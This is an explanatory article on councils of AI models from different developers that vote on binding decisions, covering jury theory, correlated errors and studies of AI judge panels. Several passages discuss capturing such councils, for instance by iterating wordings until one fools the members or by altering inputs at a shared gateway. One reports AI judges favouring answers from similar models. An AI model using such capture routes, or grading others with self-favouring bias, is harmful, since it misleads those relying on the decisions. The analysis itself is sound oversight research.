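# Councils of different AI models as decision-making bodies: reliability, capture and collusion

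## What a council of AI models is and what it is meant to achieve

A council of AI models is a group of several AI models from different developers that each judge the same matter and reach one binding decision by a fixed rule. The models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which read and produce text. Each model with a vote is a member. A decision is binding if somebody carries it out without deciding the matter again. People have long given decisions to small groups, such as appeal courts, grant panels and collegial governments. Giving them to a group of AI models is a recent idea, and people still use the word "council" for several quite different things.

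### One grant application

Suppose a ministry runs a fund for energy repairs to public buildings, and a village school applies for €80,000 to replace its heating. The fund's rules require an eligible building, a plausible budget and completion within eighteen months.

The operator is whoever runs the software, writes the members' instructions and carries out the decision. It sends five members one file containing the application, the budget, the fund's rules and the question of whether to grant or refuse the money. All five get the same text, and none sees another's answer. Each returns a vote with reasons. Four vote to grant, and the fifth votes to refuse because the heating contractor's quote has expired. The decision rule, which the ministry fixed before any application arrived, requires three votes out of five, so the school gets its money. The software then stores the file as sent, the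 instructions, the exact version of each model, and the five votes with their reasons. An auditor can later see how each member voted and run the case again, though the result may differ because language models often vary their answers between runs.

Even this easy case involves choices. The ministry could have required unanimity, or given more weight to the members with better track records. It could have sent every three-to-two split to a human official, which is called escalation. It also needs a rule for when one provider's service is down and only four votes come back.

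Software engineers already have a more general version of a council in the *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It uses different models to perform the same task or enable a single decision. The pattern is based on redundancy, the practice of installing a spare component in case the first one fails. The system can follow the majority or accept a result only when all the models agree, or a person can review the outputs and decide. CSIRO acknowledges that development effort grows in proportion to the number of models. The pattern is broader than a council, which needs models from different developers. Its known uses include a fraud detector in which Amazon's cloud business pairs two of its own models.

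### Arrangements that look similar

The simplest way to imitate a council is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. Toback's *Using an AI “Council” to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making* reports that it raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points in the original experiments. Repetition removes mistakes the model makes on only some runs, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes nearly every time. It also leaves every vote in the hands of whoever controls the model.

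Toback's own "AI council" is a single model prompted to speak in turn as an analyst, a skeptic, an evidence checker and several other characters, and finally as a synthesizer who writes the recommendation. (Toback had ChatGPT write most of the piece.) The characters may well raise objections that a plain question would not have brought out. But they share one maker and one set of training data, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge.

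Developers also use panels of AI judges to grade the answers of other models. These panels can contain different models and can vote by majority, so they work much like a council, and much of the useful evidence comes from them. But a panel's grade is only recorded, and somebody may or may not act on it, whereas a council's vote puts a decision into effect, such as paying out €80,000.

Teams of models that divide the labour are less like councils. In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, its AI agent for writing research reports. In a Microsoft blog post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gauravanand (2026) explains that one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft, and a second reviews and improves it. The system uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, it beat the single-model version of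 Researcher by 2.58 points on factual accuracy and 3.33 on breadth and depth. Microsoft reported these figures itself, and an OpenAI model did the grading. Even if the figures are accurate, they are little evidence about councils, because the two models never judge the same question independently and do not vote.

### How models come to differ

Whether five members amount to five opinions depends on how their developers made them.

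A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a program feeds the model text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It has also absorbed much of what the text contained, including errors.

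After pretraining, a model can continue documents but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers. Then they score answers the model produces itself and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Post-training shapes much of what would matter in a grant decision, including how strictly the model reads a rule, how readily it gives an applicant the benefit of the doubt, and when it declines to answer.

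In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost, but is also liable to pick up its habits and blind spots. The two models can come from different companies. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own model, R1. If a council included R1, an ordinary Llama model and one of these distilled Llama models, the distilled model would be related to both of the others.

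Models can be "differently trained" in several ways, and some matter more than others. Developers draw heavily on the same public web pages, so their pretraining data probably overlaps a lot. Differences in architecture, the layout of the network, probably matter less than one might expect, since nearly all leading models are variants of one design, the transformer. Different post-training can change a model's behaviour a lot while leaving its knowledge mostly the same. Models from different developers can even share the same pretraining, if each company tuned the same freely downloadable model.

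Council members are required to come from different developers because such models usually differ to some extent in each of these ways. The developer is also the only difference an outsider can easily verify, because companies rarely publish their training data. But using different developers is only a proxy for what the ministry needs, which is members that fail on different applications. The ministry can find out how far models from different developers do this only by measuring it.

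### Two claims

The case for a council is that it makes fewer errors than a single model and is harder to capture. A council is captured when some party, inside or outside it, gains control of its decisions against its mandate.

To reduce errors, a council has to outperform its best single member, the model that is most accurate alone on the task in question. Outperforming the average member proves little, because the ministry could have used the best model without paying for the other four.

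The argument that a council makes fewer errors goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If voters are right more often than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, points out that adding voters also makes it more likely that at least one of them dissents, which matters to anyone who publishes a council's votes. If five independent members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right in about 84% of cases and their vote is split in about 83%. With seven members the figures are 87% and 92%, so a split vote is more likely than a correct decision.

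As a council grows, the chance of a unanimous vote shrinks roughly like *p*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of members and *p* is the accuracy of each. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(*p*(1−*p*)))ⁿ. The two rates are equal when *p* is 0.8, and below that, unanimous votes become rare faster than wrong majorities do. A 3–2 vote against a school therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the council is faulty. All of this assumes that the members make mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption for models that learned from much the same web pages.

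A council's resistance to capture is separate from its accuracy, and it can have one without the other. If five members rarely fail on the same application, the majority will almost always be right, but the council is still easy to capture if one official can edit the instructions that all five receive. If five rival companies each run a mediocre model on separate machines, taking over three of them might be very hard, but the council might still turn down more deserving schools than one strong model would.

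The two claims also need different evidence. To estimate an error rate, a tester runs the council on a sample of past applications with known right answers. Someone who wants to capture the council tries different wordings until one gets through, then submits that one, so their application isn't typical. A council that decides 98% of ordinary cases correctly may fail every time against such an applicant, and a tester couldn't tell this from the 98% figure.

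No known study has yet tested a council that holds real executive power. The available evidence on either claim comes from related fields, such as voting theory, panels of AI judges and human committees, and some of it applies to AI councils better than the rest.

### Karpathy's LLM Council and the commercial versions

LLM Council, a weekend project by Andrej Karpathy, helped popularize the word "council" for a group of AI models. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published the small program in late November 2025. Its description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), says that a user can group several models together "instead of asking a question to your favorite LLM provider".

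According to VentureBeat, the program first sends the user's question to four models in parallel, by default GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model then receives the others' answers with the names removed and ranks them for accuracy and insight. Finally, a "chairman" model, by default Gemini, receives the question, all the answers and all the rankings, and writes the reply that the user reads.

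The rankings are a kind of vote, but they don't bind the chairman, which reads them along with the other material and writes the final text. This reliance on one model is the weak point of any council with a chair. Karpathy used the tool to read book chapters and noticed that the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and put Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. VentureBeat takes this as a hint that the models share biases, for instance towards long answers. It can only be a hint, because it rests on one reader's impression of some book chapters.

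The program's technical setup matters more to anyone thinking of giving such a council power. It reaches all four models through one service, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the various companies. That's convenient for a hobby project, but in a council with money to hand out, somebody could use that single point to alter what every member reads. The program also has no login and no log of who asked what. Karpathy never offered it for giving a council that kind of power, and he said from the start that it would get no support.

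Companies soon sold the same idea. Perplexity, an AI search firm, launched its Model Council in February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. Castellano's help article for subscribers, *What is Model Council?*, explains that three models answer the same query and another merges their answers into one, showing where they agree and differ. Microsoft's version, released in Researcher together with Critique, runs one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. It keeps both reports whole, and a judge model adds a summary of where they differ. Microsoft explains that the user then compares the reports and picks one or combines them. Both products give advice that the user can ignore.

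### Binding votes and AI office-holders

The closest thing to a binding vote by different models comes from cryptocurrency. GenLayer is a blockchain, a ledger that many separate computers keep jointly, for contracts that need a judgement about ordinary language or web pages. The computers that check transactions, called validators, each connect to a different language model. One validator, the leader, works out a result and proposes it. The others work through the same contract separately and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal only afterwards so that none can copy another. If a majority agrees, the result stands provisionally during an appeal period, after which, according to GenLayer, it is irreversible.

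This system has most of the features of the grant example, including the record. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* also argues explicitly that the design resists capture, because random selection stops attackers from knowing which validators to target, and an input crafted to fool one model is much less likely to fool several different ones. This is a sales argument that has not been tested. Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet* describes a network still in its trial phase, in which validators configure their own models. If many of them choose the same cheap and capable model, a random draw won't produce a mixed committee.

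No public body or company board is known to give several different models a binding vote, though one may exist. Governments have instead given official posts to single AI systems.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went furthest when it seated an AI system called SKAI on its board in September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent member with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that it votes on strategic and financial decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI, and four independent directors, all of them human, so the fund evidently doesn't count SKAI as an independent director. According to the fund's annual report for 2025, SKAI runs on one language model, AlemLLM, and had taken part in six board meetings by the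 time of the report. The fund also stresses that SKAI's data never leave its premises. This helps keep the data secret, but it also gives the fund custody of one of the directors who oversee it.

Albania's case is better known but less substantial. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a cabinet member in charge of public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). TechBriefly (2025) called the appointment symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18.

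Albania's state agency for the information society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). A year after the appointment, the agency was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but the agency has the same role as the operator in the grant example, and using a model that can't take bribes offers little protection if the people who write its instructions are open to bribery.

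Diella may not have decided any tenders in the meantime. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, spoke of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, so it was apparently not yet in use there. Under the government's newer plan, described in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella monitors technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, while people make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it. The two systems would still not be a council, since neither has a vote under the government's plan.

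## How much a majority vote can add when members share mistakes

There is little experience of binding votes by AI models, so any estimate of how much the extra votes add has to start from theory. The natural choice is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct. Every voter picks exactly one, and the majority decides. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that knowing one of them is wrong about a case makes it no more likely that another is wrong too. If all this holds, a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

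If three members each decide 80% of grant applications correctly and err independently, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Five such members would reduce it to 5.8%, and seven to 3.3%. Weaker members gain much less. Three members at 55% reach only 57.5% together, and three at 40% drop to 35.2%, because a majority vote lowers accuracy when each member is wrong more often than right.

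The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). There is such an answer to whether the village school's building is eligible under the fund's rules, but there may not be one to whether the school deserves the money more than a library does. Without a correct answer, there is no error rate for the extra votes to reduce.

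The assumption of equal skill is more of a problem when choosing between real models. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, all independently. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the ministry would do better to use the best member alone. The vote differs from the best member's judgement only when both of the others disagree with it. They correct its mistake in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of cases, but overrule it when it is right in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. The two weaker members would each have to be right 75% of the time for the vote to match the best member. Giving the better member a heavier vote can avoid this loss, if the ministry knows which member is better.

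### Why separately built members fail on the same cases

The most important assumption is that the members' votes are statistically independent. Common causes can make votes agree even when no member influences another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from the absence of influence. In the grant council, no member sees another's answer, but all five read the same file, so a misleading total in the contractor's quote may mislead all of them.

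Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the outputs decides the result. They hoped this would make critical programs more reliable. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why programs written in complete isolation should still be expected to fail together.

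Their argument needs only the fact that some cases are harder than others. Imagine a large pool of possible members from which the ministry draws at random, and let θ (theta) be the share of the pool that fails on a given case. Once the case is fixed, two members drawn separately both fail on it with probability θ². To find how often they fail together overall, average θ² over all cases. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

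Probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is a penalty for uneven difficulty. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard, which is rare in real work.

The penalty can be large. Suppose members fail with probability 0.8 on a difficult fifth of the applications and with probability 0.05 on the rest. Each member is then wrong 20% of the time overall, like the 80% members above. But the variance of θ is 0.09, so two members fail together on 13% of applications instead of 4%. A majority of three is wrong on 89.6% of the difficult applications and about 0.7% of the easy ones, or 18.5% overall, compared with 10.4% if members failed independently. The two extra models the ministry paid for therefore reduce its error rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

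Adding still more members raises the error rate, to 18.9% with five and 19.3% with seven. A very large council errs 20% of the time, the same as a single member, because it is right on every easy application and wrong on every difficult one. In general, the error rate of a very large council drawn from one pool is the share of cases that fool more than half of the pool, plus half the share that fool exactly half. Jury theorists reached the same limit by a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes by saying that a group cannot beat the facts. If the evidence in a case misleads most possible voters, adding more of them makes a wrong verdict more likely.

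Eckhardt and Lee also showed that if no case leads more than half of the pool into error, a majority vote is on average at least as good as one member drawn at random. Otherwise the vote may do worse, and the best number of voters can be modest, as in one of their examples, where it was seven.

Assuming independence is especially dangerous when the target is a very low error rate. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the user wants fewer than one failure in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They made up the difficulty distributions for illustration, because hardly any data existed at the time.

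The mathematical model compares the vote with a member drawn at random, but a council has to beat its best member, which is harder. The model also draws all members from one pool, and a council that draws on several might do better. If two members come from different pools, each with its own θ, the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance is smaller if different cases are hard for each pool, and negative if one pool tends to be strong where the other is weak. This supports using models from different developers, but only to the extent that there is evidence that those models struggle with different cases.

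### Twenty-seven programs and the dispute over them

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program that reads radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

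Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some were mistakes that any capable person might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Using programmers from two universities didn't help much, since failures at one often coincided with failures at the other. Experience didn't help much either, as the most seasoned real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

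The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that it had not tested the method properly. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, that they were not required to follow a development procedure, and that both the acceptance test and the program were too small. They said a stricter procedure would have eliminated most of the faults, and pointed to a later UCLA study in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

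In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had never tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, which harms a voting system just as much. They added that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The reply is partisan and quotes the critics to rebut them, but its central point, that a claim about joint failures requires counting them, looks right to an outsider.

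In a second experiment, led by NASA, four universities produced 20 programs, and Kelly himself took part. According to Knight and Leveson, its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption of independence. Two other NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

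Voting still helped a great deal in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million cases, while a vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed about once in a million cases, given their separate failure rates. Someone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk about fortyfold.

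In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models as the programmers. They used five coding agents (systems in which a model writes and runs code) with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. In a million further cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

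Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. A vote can easily overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of its three members share. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no vote could have beaten the best single program.

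Writing geometry code is very different from judging grant applications, and the failure rates in both experiments were far lower than should be expected in a task that needs judgement. The numbers therefore don't apply to grant applications, though the mechanism probably does, since it requires only that some applications be harder than others.

### Counting effective votes

A council's members usually make related mistakes to some degree. The standard measure of this is the error correlation, phi, which is 0 if two members' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. For two members with the same error rate *q*, phi is (*b* − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), where *b* is the share of cases on which both fail. In the example with difficult and easy applications, phi is (0.13 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.56.

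From phi one can estimate how many unrelated votes would carry as much information as the council's actual ones:

Effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean phi)

Here *k* is the number of members, and the mean runs over all pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *k* unrelated answers divides the variance by *k*. When every pair of answers has correlation phi, averaging divides the variance only by the factor in the formula. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the same general point about numerical estimates, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

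With a mean phi of 0.4, five members amount to 1.9 effective votes and nine members to 2.1. Adding more members can't raise the number above 1 / mean phi, which is 2.5 here. These figures are realistic, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean phi of about 0.39 in one panel of nine AI judges. The ceiling disappears only if the average correlation keeps falling as members join. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that large groups can still converge on the truth under that condition, even with considerable correlation among some voters. A nation of voters might meet the condition, but a council probably can't, because a limited number of developers make capable models and each new model is likely to have trained on much the same text.

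The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right, partly because an average can hide a bloc. Suppose three of five members are copies of one model under different names, and the other two are unrelated to them and to each other. Three of the ten pairs then have a phi of 1 and seven have a phi of 0, so the mean is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.3 effective votes. But the three copies always vote together and form a majority, so that one model's vote decides every outcome.

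A majority's accuracy can vary widely even when the members' individual accuracy and the correlation between each pair are fixed. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) considers three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every two. Their majority could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 84.4% for independent jurors of the same skill. Correlated jurors can therefore do worse than one juror alone or better than three independent ones.

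Where the joint mistakes fall explains this apparent paradox. At both extremes, any two of the three jurors are wrong together 10% of the time. At the favourable extreme, all three are wrong together on the same 10% of cases, and at most one is wrong on the rest. At the unfavourable extreme, each pair is wrong together on a different 10%, so the majority is wrong 30% of the time. Phi is calculated from two members at a time, so it can't distinguish these situations. Eckhardt and Lee had expressed a similar doubt about reducing all this to one correlation figure.

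The same thing happens with members drawn from one pool. In every row of the table below, each member is wrong 20% of the time. Phi is 0 in the first row and about 0.56 in the other three. The percentages are the majority's error rates.

| How the members' mistakes are spread | Three members | Five members | Very large council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% error on every case | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Certain error on 12.3% of cases, 8.75% error on the rest | 14.2% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
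| 80% error on 20% of cases, 5% error on the rest | 18.5% | 18.9% | 20% |
| 65% error on 30.8% of cases, no error on the rest | 22.1% | 23.5% | 30.8% |

Two councils of five can have the same accuracy and the same phi, yet one makes about a third fewer errors than a single member and the other nearly a fifth more. Voting does little extra harm on cases that every member gets wrong, because a single member would have got them wrong anyway. It does more harm on cases that a modest majority of the pool gets wrong, because a single member has a fair chance of being right and the vote removes most of that chance. Anyone testing a council should therefore count wrong majorities directly and use phi to help explain them.

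### Reading a split vote

People can also misread votes by assuming that a council that often splits is unreliable or that a unanimous one is trustworthy.

Even independent members disagree more often as their number grows. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie count dissent as visible only if each side has at least two votes, because a single mistake can produce a lone dissenter. Even under this strict definition, if members are less than 80% accurate, the probability of visible dissent approaches 1 faster than the probability of a correct majority does as members are added.

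Below that accuracy, visible dissent eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority as members are added. This happens at 14 members if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time. At 80% or above it never happens, but visible dissent still becomes common. Twenty independent members who are each right 90% of the time would have a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases and visible dissent in about 61%. Most councils will have far fewer than twenty members.

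The margin of a vote does, however, indicate how likely the majority is to be right. Among independent members with equal accuracy *p*, the odds that the majority is right are (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power of the margin. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 members at 70% accuracy, whose majority is right 93.8% of the time in general but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. With five such members, a 3–2 majority has a margin of one vote and is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single member. A 4–1 majority is right about 93% of the time, and a unanimous one almost 99%.

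These last figures do not hold when members share mistakes. Five independent members who are each right 80% of the time would be unanimous in about a third of cases, and one in a thousand of those unanimous votes would be wrong. In the example with difficult and easy applications, members of the same accuracy are unanimous more often, in 68% of cases, but nearly one in ten of those votes is wrong. Fewer splits than independence predicts can therefore be a sign of shared mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues caution that easy questions and unequal skill can also make splits rarer, so a tester has to allow for both before drawing that conclusion.

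## Choosing members: how often models from different developers err together

The ministry can't work out from theory how often models from different developers fail on the same cases. Since 2025 researchers have measured this on a large scale, mostly with exam questions. The results suggest that models from five companies won't give five independent opinions.

### Hundreds of models, the same wrong answers

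In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used recorded answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the AI platform Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions).

On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both erred would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they picked at random. Real pairs did so 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Every pair on that leaderboard shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

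Random picking is a weak baseline, because examiners write some wrong options to be tempting, and two students who had never met would fall for the same ones. Applying the figure to a council that can only grant or refuse is also a problem, because such a vote has just one wrong answer, so two members who are both wrong always agree. The ministry needs to know how often both are wrong, which phi measures. The 60% is good evidence that models have a lot in common, but it can't go into the formula for effective votes.

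The third dataset is closer to grant decisions. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated any difference from their own rating as the model's error. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation probably comes from mistakes in the human ratings. If a researcher rated one résumé too harshly, every model looks too generous on it, and their "errors" match. The ministry would have the same problem if it tested members against its own past decisions.

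Kim and colleagues then found that having the same developer raised two models' agreement on shared errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on Helm, but had no clear effect on the résumés. On Helm, agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, six times the effect of a shared developer. A ministry that appointed the most accurate models would therefore tend to choose models that err alike.

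Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a more careful measure. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means identical answers. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions aren't treated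 as fully disagreeing. For yes-or-no votes by two equally accurate members, CAPA without those probabilities equals phi.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. A faulty answer key could produce part of this trend. Strong models get few questions wrong, so questions with a wrong official answer make up a larger share of their recorded errors, and strong models that answer these questions correctly are all marked wrong. On multiple-choice tests, models can also share a preference for certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest shared pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, but that it depended on one very small model.

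Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is closer to what council members do. Nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This is probably because a judge misses mistakes it would have made itself. Many applicants now draft their budgets with AI, so a council member may miss errors made by a similar model.

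### A panel of nine judges

Kohli calculated how many votes a panel is worth, which Kim and colleagues did not do. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. By that standard, each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

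The mean phi of 0.39 made the nine judges worth 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, so a ministry that stopped checking unanimous decisions would let through one wrong decision in every eleven on material like this.

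The main reason for caution about these numbers is that people often disagree about how to label the items. If 55 people say "contradicts" and 45 say "leaves it open", nine models that all choose the second answer are counted as erring together, even though the item may have no correct answer. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items with the most human disagreement. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67, so ambiguity explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

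Kohli's adjustment for difficulty is less convincing. The 94% prediction adjusts for difficulty by sorting items by how much people disagreed about them. By this measure, difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer sorting. But the method can't detect items that people find obvious and language models find hard. The rest of the shortfall could therefore still be Eckhardt and Lee's uneven difficulty, with some items harder for the models but not for human readers. This makes no difference to the ministry, because the majority is wrong in either case.

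A second experiment addresses the complaint about labels by using 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice doesn't depend on a poll. The mean phi was 0.44, the effective number of votes was 1.99, and the panel scored 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. Some of this correlation may exist because all nine judges leaned towards whichever answer came first. Kohli used the same nine models as before, most of which their developers have since replaced, so the experiment can't show whether newer models behave the same way.

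### Does a different developer help?

In Kohli's panel, pairs of judges from the same developer were only 0.047 more correlated than pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. But the panel's nine judges came from seven developers and included only two same-developer pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, so the comparison rests on little data. On RewardBench the difference was 0.109.

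Several studies from 2026 had more pairs to compare. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families (a family is roughly one developer's models), including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, which varied in model family and prompt, to check product data for online shops. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 freely downloadable models from five families. Its figures in the table come from simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity as it processes a claim, not to its written answer.

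The table gives the mean phi in each study. The last two columns apply the formula for effective votes to a council of five.

| Study and task | Phi, same family | Phi, different families | Five members, one family | Five members, five families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 votes | 2.0 votes |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 votes | 1.8 votes |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.9 votes | 2.0 votes |
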